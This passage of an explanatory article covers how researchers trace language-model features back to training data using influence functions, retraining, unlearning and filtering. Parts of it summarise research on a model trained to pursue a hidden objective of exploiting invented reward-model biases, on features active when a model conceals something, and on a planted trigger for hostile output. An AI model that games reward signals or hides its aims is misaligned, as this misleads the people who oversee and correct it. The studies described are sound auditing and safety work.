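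The crudest, gradient similarity, ignores curvature by treating $H$ as the identity matrix. In the example above, it would give the leaflet and the thread the same score. To save memory, the researchers also compressed each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. If a gradient shrinks from a billion numbers to 10,000, its cosine similarity with another gradient typically changes by about 0.01.

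TrackStar also works on compressed gradients, but it estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together across training documents and queries.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates this with far fewer entries by using the fact that, at a single token, the gradient for each weight is one input multiplied by one output-side gradient. It keeps one table of how the inputs vary together and another for the output-side gradients, two million entries in all, and inverts them separately. This assumes that the inputs and the output-side gradients vary independently of each other. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by going through the data again to correct the curvature along each direction K-FAC found. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the correction and used plain K-FAC in their main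 tests.

Most studies also adjust for gradient size, because a few documents with huge gradients would otherwise top every list. Dividing each gradient by its length prevents this but favours very short texts, in which a single word can make up much of the gradient. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

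### Tracing the latents of a dictionary

In December 2025, one researcher applied influence functions to a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Here $\theta$ stood for the autoencoder's weights, so the scores estimate only how documents influenced the autoencoder's training, not Gemma's.

For each of 20 latents, $m$ was the latent's highest activation on a passage. The researcher ranked 10,000 documents from the Pile by influence and compared the top 200 with the 200 that activated the latent most. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.468 ± 0.190. This corresponds to about 127 shared documents. Two random lists would share about four, for a similarity of 0.01. The write-up gives 0.02, which is the fraction of each list that would be shared. For a latent that responds to the word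 "short", the influential documents included Wikipedia articles on short films, short stories and cost curves.

This looks like good news for anyone who uses top-activating examples as a guide to origin, but the design inflates the overlap. The passages used to compute $m$ were themselves the top-activating ones, as the researcher acknowledged. The project log describes a further problem. In place of the dictionary's real loss, this experiment used the sum of the squared latent activations. If we set $H$ aside and look at one token, the score of a document with activation vector $x$ for a query with vector $q$ is then proportional to

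$$f_j(x)\,\big((x - b)\cdot(q - b)\big)$$

A document's score is multiplied by its own activation, $f_j(x)$, so a document that doesn't activate the latent scores zero. The lists of influential and top-activating documents were therefore bound to resemble each other. The sample of 10,000 documents was also small enough that 200 documents made up 2% of it, and the researcher expected less overlap in a larger sample. Even so, for some latents the influential documents were rarely the top-activating ones, and those latents would be worth following up.

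A second experiment used the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions as $m$, along with the dictionary's reconstruction loss, so it needed no query passages. It covered 50 pairs of latents and 1,000 documents. Half the pairs were random, and the other half had similar directions and tended to activate on the same documents. One of these similar pairs was a latent labelled as the "t" after an apostrophe and another labelled as negative sentiment, which responds to "can't" and "won't".

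The researcher expected the documents that push two latents together to activate both on the same tokens, and the documents that pull them apart to activate them on different tokens. The results didn't support this. In one pair, for statistics and mathematical expressions, both latents were active on the same double hyphens in the document that most pushed them together, as expected. But another pair responded to the first and second digits of dates both in documents that pushed the latents together and in documents that pulled them apart. For the random pairs, the influential documents often barely activated either latent. A shared feature for floaters and vision loss might also come partly from documents where both appear, but this experiment provides no evidence for that.

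### Using a feature direction as the target

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, traced the model's own training, though only its fine-tuning. The usual choice for $m$ is the loss on a test example, which can pull in documents that merely share its wording. They instead used the activation of a direction $v$ on the test example:

$$m = v \cdot a(x, \theta)$$

where $a(x, \theta)$ is the model's activation vector for text $x$ at one layer. The direction can come from a dictionary or from any other method.

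They also derived a series of cheaper scores, which helps explain when top-activating documents should be influential. First, treat $H$ as the identity matrix. Next, assume that a parameter change affects the activation vector on the test text in the same way as on the training text. The score then depends only on how the training example's loss would push the activation vector along $v$. Replacing this push with the difference between the activation on the training answer and the activation on the model's own answer gives a score called Projection Difference. Dropping the model's own answer leaves the Vector Filter:

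$$v \cdot a(z, \theta)$$

This is how strongly the training example activates the direction. An activation search is therefore a very rough influence estimate, and it can fail at each step of the derivation. The last step matters most for common subjects. If the model already writes "see an ophthalmologist" whenever someone mentions floaters, another example with that answer will activate the direction strongly but change the model very little.

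For their main tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were harmful or wrong, and training on such examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The target directions represented two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the top ones, fine-tuned again, and had a language model score the result for the trait from 0 to 100.

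For Qwen's "evil" trait, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Fine-tuning on the full code dataset gave a score near 1, while fine-tuning on the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times higher. The Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where wrong sums have little obvious connection to evil. For sycophancy, Projection Difference was the best method on the opinion and medical data.

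The costs differed far more than the results. Scoring 1,000 examples took this long, leaving out the time needed to invert the Hessian:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

On a more realistic dataset of 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, the Vector Filter worked best, though it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections, though within the margin of error, and better once the selection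 exceeded 10% of the data.

Kowal and colleagues also used dictionary latents to group the training examples. For each latent, they added up the influence of all the examples that activate it, which gives a list of subjects instead of a list of documents. They tested this on a question about how to get revenge, which the model had answered violently, mentioning identity checks and free-speech laws. The top latents were about legal terms, tax relief and food under ordinary influence functions, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. The top latent scored nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence, but this ratio means little because ordinary influence functions measure effects on a loss, while Concept Influence measures effects on an activation. The better evidence is that removing whole groups and fine-tuning again changed the trait more when the groups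 were chosen with Concept Influence.

These tests used trait directions, and the only test on dictionary features was much smaller. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter children's-story model to write hostile text whenever the prompt contained a trigger. They compared crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, from before and after this training and picked the features whose directions had changed most, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Ranking training examples by their influence on those features separated the hostile examples from the ordinary ones with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score 0.5. Influence rankings can therefore trace a feature to its training examples, at least when half the data are hostile and look nothing like the rest. The documents behind an eye-symptom feature would be much rarer and harder to distinguish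 from similar documents.

### Dividing a document's influence among features

A feature can also be the part of a training document that gets the credit. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, asked which training example affected a model's answer to a test question, and through which features. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into the middle of a fine-tuned model. Let $r_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ on the training example, $G(r)$ the gradient of that example's loss for the weights after the dictionary, and $g$ the gradient of the test question's loss. The influence that passes through latent $j$ is

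$$I_j = -g \cdot H^{-1}\left(r_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j}\right)$$

A latent gets credit only if it is active on the training example and changing its activation would change how the example updates the later weights.

Computing the scores one latent at a time took about 40 seconds for each pair of training and test examples on a Llama model with a billion parameters. Yu and colleagues changed the order of the derivatives, which let them get the scores for every latent from one backward pass and cut the time to about 2.2 seconds. That is still too slow for a whole dataset, so they calculated scores only for the 1 to 10% of training examples whose gradients were most similar to the test example's.

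For a question about why the Earth's rotation makes Orion seem to change position, the most influential training example was a question about when the Earth's rotation makes the stars appear to move across the sky. One of the main latents was active on "Earth rotating on its axis". For a medical question about a wheezing eight-year-old, the method identified a training question about a different sign of severe asthma.

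To test the scores, the researchers averaged them over the training examples and switched off the latents that ranked highest. On a set of science questions, switching off 50 latents changed 65% of the Llama model's answers, and switching off 100 changed 96%. Switching off latents chosen by activation size, by frequency or at random changed fewer answers. Keeping only the latents ranked highest by influence also preserved more answers than keeping only those chosen by the other methods.

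These are good results for the features but hardly test the link to training data. The researchers switched off parts of a finished model and never removed a training example. They also didn't compare their rankings with those of standard attribution methods. They warn that the scores may miss how features form, and the calculation can't in fact show how the latents formed, because it holds the dictionary and all the weights before it fixed. For the eye-symptom feature, it could show that a leaflet affected a diagnosis through the feature, but not that the leaflet helped create the feature.

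### Curvature, random seeds and the choice of query

The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A neural network's loss is usually flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train until it stops falling. This can greatly change the estimated influences. If the second curvature in the worked example were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the thread's influence would drop from 0.85 to −0.75, and the leaflet's would be zero.

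Researchers usually deal with this by choosing a version of $H$ that can't be negative, by adding a constant to every curvature, or both. The choice of constant affects the result. In the example, adding 1 brings the thread's influence back to 0.83, but adding 0.6 gives 4.04. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, such fixes also change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing a document. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, accept this and interpret the score as how strongly the trained model would respond to extra weight on a sentence. They retrain the model to measure the effect of removing the sentence.

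Even with a perfect formula, influence estimates would vary with chance details of training, such as the order of the data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then changed only the order of two training images. The first image had a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Three common attribution methods produced inconsistent lists of influential images when the order of the data changed.

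Averaging an example's effect over many runs helps, but the average doesn't settle which examples matter most. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. The averages are equal, but the first example matters more to someone who will train once, and the second to someone who will train many times and keep the best model. Panda and colleagues instead propose measuring how easily one could distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. They show that, for training with many small steps, a single number $\mu$ can summarise this. It is the distance between two bell curves, measured in standard deviations, and they estimate it from gradients collected during one run.

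By this standard, most single documents would have no detectable effect on a feature. Suppose the similarity between the directions for floaters and vision loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing Brady's page would lower it by 0.0002. Then $\mu$ is 0.01 in size, and detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 80,000 models trained with the page and 80,000 trained without it.

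The ranking also depends on the text chosen as the query. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by finding every sentence they could with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and training one GPT-2-style model with those sentences in its data and one without them. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed.

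The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but it was at most 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method. Ranking sentences by the words they shared with the query needs no gradients, and it found the right sentences for reflexives every time. However, it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four constructions.

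The remaining sentences weren't all mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it plausibly helps a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". The results for facts are harder to defend. Among the most influential Wikipedia sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. An influence search for the link between floaters and retinal detachment might return mostly pages about one or the other. Such pages could have helped the model learn the words but not the connection.

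One remedy is to subtract each document's influence on a closely matched text. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Without the subtraction, the rankings were poor for reflexives and one other construction. For the eye-symptom feature, a researcher could subtract each document's influence on "floaters for the swimming pool" from its influence on "floaters in my left eye". This should remove documents that matter only because of the word "floaters".

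### Scoring groups of documents

Single documents have such small and noisy effects that it makes sense to study groups, but a group's effect doesn't equal the sum of its documents' scores, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. If a training set contains two copies of a leaflet, removing either one changes little because the other remains, while removing both could change a lot. The paper also describes a case in which the document was the wrong unit. Researchers had used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected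 for this and suppressed 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

Dai and colleagues provide the best evidence that influence scores can identify a group of training examples that matters. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they averaged the target over several hundred sentence pairs so that no single query could dominate. They set aside every sentence that matched a filter for the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from scratch. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

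Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns in all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing these sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing those that shared the most words with the queries. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and only 0.3 on any other. The largest drops were mostly for patterns the models had barely learned, which suggests that well-learned patterns have other support.

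An earlier experiment on concept directions, reported by Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, had a very different result. They studied two concepts in image classifiers trained on a tenth of ImageNet: snakes, and the boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one. They ranked the training images by their influence on each concept using TRAK, an attribution method that combines compressed gradients from several trained models. They then removed up to 10,000 of the highest-ranked images and retrained the networks. A simple classifier applied to the networks' activations detected both concepts just as well as before.

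Konz and colleagues conclude that many images each contribute a little to a concept, so no small set is essential. This is plausible, since most of the images had similar scores, but the test was not very sensitive. They measured whether a new classifier could still find the concept, so the concept's direction could have moved without affecting the result. For the boundary concept, there were only 20 test images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points. TRAK may also have picked the wrong images.

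An eye-symptom feature in a large language model is probably more like the snakes than a half-learned grammatical rule, because many leaflets, news stories and forum threads describe the same few symptoms. If so, removing the 10,000 most influential documents might leave the feature intact even if the ranking were correct. A more sensitive test would remove increasingly large groups of influential documents, track the angle between floaters and vision loss, and compare each result with the result of removing an equally large random group of eye-related documents.

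## Changing the training documents and retraining the model

An influence score predicts how a feature would change if the training data had been different. The most direct way to test this prediction, and the link between a feature and its training documents, is to change the documents, retrain the model and measure the feature in the new model. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the change to the documents must have caused any difference in the feature larger than the normal variation between runs.

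The comparison needs a control, because removing any documents changes a model slightly. Suppose the cosine similarity between the directions for floaters and vision loss averages 0.70 in models trained on all the data, 0.62 in models trained without 10,000 eye-related documents, and 0.69 in models trained without 10,000 random ones. The content of the eye-related documents accounts for a drop of 0.07, and the other 0.01 comes from having less text. Repeating each run with several seeds shows whether 0.07 is large compared with the differences between runs on identical data.

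Removing documents and retraining the model tests whether a feature can form from the rest of the data. If other documents can take their place, the feature may still form, even though the removed documents helped form it the first time. Adding copies of documents tests whether repetition makes the feature stronger or makes it appear earlier in training. Adding documents about an invented subject tests whether they can produce a feature for that subject, which no other training documents cover.

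### The text behind induction heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) combined influence scores with retraining to trace individual units of a language model back to training documents. They mostly studied induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated sequences. If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again later, the induction head finds the token that followed the first "Dr" and makes "Okafor" more likely.

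An attention head has four weight matrices of its own. Two determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and two determine what it carries over from them. Chen and colleagues restricted the influence formula to these weights and used it to estimate how each training sample affects the head's copying. To measure copying, they repeated blocks of random tokens and added up how much the head raised the logit of the correct next token. They used random tokens so that the measure would reflect copying rather than knowledge of particular words.

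Restricting the formula greatly reduces the compute it needs, but leaves out indirect effects. For example, induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. If a document helped an induction head only by improving a previous-token head, the restricted formula would show no influence from that document on the induction head.

The researchers trained four Pythia models from scratch, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original settings and data order. For each model, they scored every training sample from the period when the head formed, about 800,000 to 1.2 million samples. They selected roughly the top tenth and retrained the model from the start of that period or earlier, either discarding the gradients from the selected samples or adding extra copies of them. As controls, they did the same with random samples.

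Ignoring the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction head in all four models, and adding extra copies made it form sooner. Changing the same number of random samples had little effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar. Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter control for induction heads, using samples that matched the selected ones in repeated word sequences, source and other properties. Adding the matched samples helped less than adding the selected ones, so the scores reflected more than simple repetition.

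However, the induction heads eventually reached about the same strength in every version. They continued to develop even when the model did not learn from 95% of the samples during part of the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads depend on the training data as a whole, and that the influential samples mainly affect how quickly they form. A researcher who compared eye features at a single early checkpoint could similarly mistake a delayed feature for a lost one.

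The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX, code, database rows and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". For two larger models, OLMo-2 1B and 7B, they included alphabetical word lists and tables of monthly figures, but the researchers didn't retrain these models.

Chen and colleagues then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text to the training data raised the heads' scores by 10 to 16% in the four Pythia models. The effect evidently came from the structure of the text, which many different documents could supply. Listing the influential documents without noticing what they had in common would give a misleading account of where the heads came from.

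The changes also affected in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Chen and colleagues measured it as

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - \bar L_{0:50}$$

where $L_{500}$ is the loss at the 500th token and $\bar L_{0:50}$ is the average over the first 50. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.1, the score is −0.9, and a more negative score is better. In-context learning got worse when the researchers held back the induction heads and better when they sped them up.

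This supports an old hypothesis that induction heads cause much of in-context learning, but repetitive text could also have improved the heads and in-context learning separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. A stronger test would be to suppress the heads in the retrained models and check whether the advantage in in-context learning disappears.

Chen and colleagues say their method could target neurons and dictionary features, but they did not test either by retraining. They give top-ranked samples for two features from a Pythia-70M dictionary, one associated with LaTeX formulas and one with line breaks. For dictionary features, the method also uses the feature's encoder and decoder weights, which belong to the dictionary. A score based on those weights would describe a dictionary-origin link, so the paper provides no tested model-origin link for a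 dictionary feature.

They also found that one induction head's score in the 160-million-parameter Pythia fell by 0.26 after a change in the data, while other heads grew stronger. Similarly, if an eye-symptom latent disappeared after retraining, another latent might have taken over its role, which would complicate a search for the eye feature in the retrained model.

### A feature for an invented study

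Researchers can avoid much of the search for a feature's source by training a model on documents about something they invented. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning in imitation of human judgement. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They attributed the biases to a fictional Oxford study and had a language model write paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents about them. They trained Haiku on these documents, then fine-tuned it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

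The Anthropic team that had found Haiku's preeclampsia features also examined this model. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost only on passages about the fictional study or its biases. But it also fired on all 100 short questions and requests that the team formatted as chats with an assistant. Without the chat format, it fired only on a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the invented biases was about poems.

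Reward models supposedly prefer poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The researchers left this bias and four others out of fine-tuning, so the model had never trained on examples of the behaviour, but it often added such verses anyway. In one case, suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model ended a list of law schools by urging the user to call the emergency services if they saw a crime. Suppressing the features cut the share of such endings from 42% to 6%.

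In a third example, the model was asked for the best soup ingredient and answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but features that respond to recipes in general contributed more. The team thinks this is because fine-tuning had directly rewarded chocolate in recipes. If so, the behaviour came from both the planted documents and fine-tuning.

The Oxford study never took place, so the model could have learned about it only from the planted documents and from fine-tuning data derived from them. The passages that most activate the feature therefore point to its source. Marks and colleagues describe reading a feature's top passages as a form of training data attribution, which is reasonable here because so few documents mention the study. Many pages describe floaters, so the top passages for a floaters feature would show only that they activate it, not that the model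 learned it from them.

Even when the source is known, it is unclear how much of the feature the documents created. Haiku might already have had a feature for flaws in AI training, which the documents then narrowed to the invented biases. The team also trained its dictionary on the planted documents, and these may have influenced which latents it learned. Marks and colleagues got better features for the biases when they trained their dictionaries on pretraining text alone than when 3.4% of the text came from fine-tuning.

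A model trained without the planted documents could help answer this. Marks and colleagues trained such models, which exploited the biases much less. But the researchers compared the models' behaviour, not their features, so the models trained without the documents might still have a similar feature. Those models also skipped a whole stage of training. A better control would be a model trained on the same number of invented documents about something unrelated, such as biases in weather forecasts.

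Anthropic later reproduced the experiment in an open model and again found a relevant feature. The replication's saved training stages let outsiders look for features before and after the model was trained on the planted text. One such comparison, *when are concealment features learned*, examines features that are more active when the model conceals something and lists one of them as absent from the original model. Such comparisons can show that a feature changed during a stage, but not whether the documents' content caused the change or any further training would have done the same.

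### Why unlearning is weaker evidence

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers sometimes use unlearning instead, which adjusts a finished model so that it performs worse on chosen documents. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning to check where the social reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 came from.

One study sorted a model's training data into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents. It then estimated each sampled document's influence on four multiple-choice tests and averaged the results within each group. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, but the group averages showed a clear pattern. The averages for SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those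 for the other three tests, which correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86.

Literature in a customer-support format had the most positive influence on SocialIQA of any group. Matlin and colleagues found that its documents were short, rich in dialogue and full of "I" and "you". The same group had a negative influence on the other three tests.

To check these estimates, the researchers had the model unlearn the most influential documents in each topic, and separately an equal number of random documents from the same topic. They did this three times for each of the 24 topics. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents, in percentage points:

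| Test | Subject | Extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific and technical knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores were clearly useful for social reasoning, but for ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the supposedly influential ones. Choosing the random documents from the same topic was a good decision, since otherwise the SocialIQA result might have shown only that literature matters for social reasoning. Matlin and colleagues also tested two other open models. Unlearning had similarly selective effects in them, but the most influential groups were different.

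This test uses unlearning, which changes the finished model's weights instead of retraining the model without the documents. Changing the weights can damage an ability that the documents didn't help create, although Ai2 describes the test as deleting the data that most shaped an ability.

The simple unit from the earlier account of gradient descent shows why. After one training step on "floaters in my left eye", or $a = (2, 1, 0)$, its weights were $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ and its response to that phrase was 0.5. It had never trained on "no side vision in my left eye", or $b = (2, 0, 1)$. Suppose researchers now make it unlearn $b$ with a step of the same size in the opposite direction:

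$$w = (0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0) - 0.1 \times (2,\ 0,\ 1) = (0,\ 0.1,\ -0.1)$$

The response to the floaters phrase falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the unit never trained on the vision phrase and retraining without it would have changed nothing. The drop therefore wrongly suggests that the vision phrase was an important source of the response. Similarly, researchers could damage a model's eye-symptom feature by making the model unlearn a leaflet that a clinic printed after training ended.

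Unlearning can also exaggerate the importance of documents that did contribute. When a model trains without a leaflet, it can learn the same facts from other pages, but unlearning the leaflet doesn't let the model relearn those facts from the other pages. The result also depends on the settings. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that unlearning identified influential datasets more accurately than earlier methods. However, a variant that needs less compute, which unlearns the test data and then measures the loss on each training dataset, was sensitive to the batch size, learning rate and number of steps.

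### Filtering text out of pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge, such as biology. They filtered either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens out of educational web pages, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data.

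Filtering tokens worked much better than filtering whole documents. In the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder raised the loss on medical text so much that a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop on biology or other subjects.

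Removing only the documents about eye disease might therefore leave a lot of relevant text behind, such as a novel in which a character complains of floaters. Rathi and Radford also tried leaving the medical tokens in place but not training the model to predict them. The model still receives these tokens as input and can learn to represent them when they help predict the words that follow, so a test of a feature's origin should remove or replace them.

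Rathi and Radford evaluated their models by loss, exam questions and free-form answers. These measures can't show what happened to a particular feature. A model could do badly on a medical exam and still represent eye symptoms, or lose one latent and answer just as well using others.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined their models' internals, but they added text instead of filtering it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on 20.1 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, with two models trained from different seeds at each share. They then trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head to distinguish toxic from harmless text.

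The classifiers were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). More heads also reached high accuracy. So the added text improved the model's representation of toxicity, but the small difference suggests that most of what the classifiers used was available without 4chan.

The experiment had no control with an equal amount of harmless forum text. The model with 4chan text was trained on more tokens in total, and the added text included slang and arguments as well as abuse, so toxicity may not account for the whole difference. A classifier can also improve even if the model has no new feature, because the classifier can combine any information in the activations.

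In a companion experiment with tiny networks, Li and colleagues measured how much a feature's direction overlapped with those of other features. They defined the entanglement of feature $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. When a feature was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it fell as they added more examples. If the same is true of language models, removing some of the eye-related text might leave the eye-symptom feature in place but make it overlap more with features for other illnesses. A search that only asks whether the feature still exists would miss this.

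Filtering can also fail because the model learned the relevant material at an earlier stage. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, describes fine-tuning experiments with Olmo 3 7B. Filtering worked when bad behaviour came from a known, narrow source, but many broad behaviours returned even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples. The best guess offered in the post is that fine-tuning elicits these behaviours by shifting the model into an assistant-like mode, with refusal as the main exception. If an eye-symptom feature had already formed during pretraining, removing medical conversations from the fine-tuning data would reveal little about the feature's origin.

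### A retraining experiment for the eye feature

None of these studies removed documents from a language model's training data and then looked for the same dictionary feature in the retrained model. Researchers could afford to do this with a small open model, such as the smallest Olmicro. They would first have to confirm that the model has an eye-symptom latent that reappears when they train the dictionary again, responds to both floaters and vision loss, and affects the model's predictions.

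One aim would be to find out whether the two symptoms share a feature because they appear in the same documents. Removing those documents would also reduce the total amount of text about each symptom, so removal alone would not be enough. The invented collection of 1,000,000 documents from earlier illustrates how to separate the effect of the symptoms appearing together from the effect of having less text about each. The last three columns count the documents that still mention each symptom and those that still mention both.

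| Run | Documents removed | Floaters left | Vision loss left | Both left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 2,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| Random | 1,600 at random | About 1,997 | About 4,992 | About 799 |
| Joint | The 800 with both, plus 800 on other subjects | 1,200 | 4,200 | 0 |
| Separate | 800 with only floaters, 800 with only vision loss | 1,200 | 4,200 | 800 |
| All | All 6,200 with either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

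The joint and separate runs have the same number of documents about each symptom but differ in whether any document mentions both. The documents removed in these two runs should also be similar in length, source and style. Otherwise, one run might lose mostly medical leaflets and the other mostly forum threads. The last run needs its own control, with 6,200 random documents removed.

Splitting each of the 800 joint documents into one part with the floaters passages and another with the vision-loss passages would allow an even closer comparison. It would separate the symptoms while keeping nearly all the wording.

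A keyword search alone would miss documents with phrases such as "a curtain over my eye". Researchers could also look for documents that activate the latent and use a medical classifier to select others, and they would have to find copies and paraphrases. In every run, they should replace the removed documents with unrelated text from a reserve to keep the amount of training the same. Runs that share a seed should also have the same starting weights and keep the remaining documents in the same order.

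Matching the feature across retrained models is harder than matching latents from two dictionaries for the same model, because each retrained model can arrange its activation vectors differently. The same direction may mean something else in another model. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the similarity between the floaters and vision-loss directions within each model, then comparing that similarity across models.

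To match individual latents, they could train a dictionary on each model, using the same text every time, and run the same test passages through all the models. For latent $j$ in the original model and latent $k$ in a retrained one, they would calculate the correlation between the activations:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t (f_j(t) - \bar f_j)(g_k(t) - \bar g_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_j(t) - \bar f_j)^2 \, \sum_t (g_k(t) - \bar g_k)^2}}$$

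Here $f_j(t)$ and $g_k(t)$ are the two activations at token $t$, and a bar means an average over all the tokens. Suppose the original latent has activations of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0 on a floaters token, a vision-loss token and three unrelated tokens. A new latent with activations of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the same tokens would have a correlation of 0.61 with the original. The new latent might count as a match even though it doesn't respond to vision loss, so researchers should also check each symptom separately.

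The unchanged runs would show how often the latent reappears when the documents stay the same. If only three of five unchanged models have a matching latent, its absence from one altered model is weak evidence that changing the documents removed it. Researchers should also suppress each matching latent and check whether words such as "ophthalmologist" become less likely, as they do in the original model.

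Including the control for the last run, there are six kinds of run. Five seeds for each would mean 30 models, which would take about a month to pretrain on one machine at a day per model. If the similarity between the two directions has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the standard error of the difference between two sets of five would be about 0.013. The experiment could detect a drop of 0.07 but might easily miss one of 0.02.

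If similarity were lower in the joint run than in the separate run, that would be good evidence that training on documents that mention both symptoms helped combine them in one feature. If similarity fell equally far below the random run in both, the amount of text about the symptoms would matter more than their co-occurrence. If it fell in neither, but the feature disappeared when all 6,200 documents were removed, the feature would depend on eye-related text in general, and no small group of documents would be essential to it.

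The feature might still appear in a model retrained without any of the 6,200 documents. The search could have missed some relevant text, or the latent could represent any symptom that needs urgent attention, which the model can learn from pages about chest pain. Testing the latent on other urgent symptoms would help distinguish these explanations. If the feature appeared later than usual but reached its normal strength, the removed documents would have affected when it formed, as the repetitive text did for induction heads.

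An invented symptom would avoid the problem of missed documents. Researchers could make up a word such as "glimmets" and write 800 documents in which patients report glimmets along with loss of vision. A second set of 800 would pair glimmets with earache. They would then train one group of models on each set and compare the new word's direction across the two groups. If it is closer to vision loss in the first group and to earache in the second, the planted documents must have caused the difference. This would show that co-occurrence can produce a family of related symptoms, but not that it produced the real family that includes floaters and vision loss.

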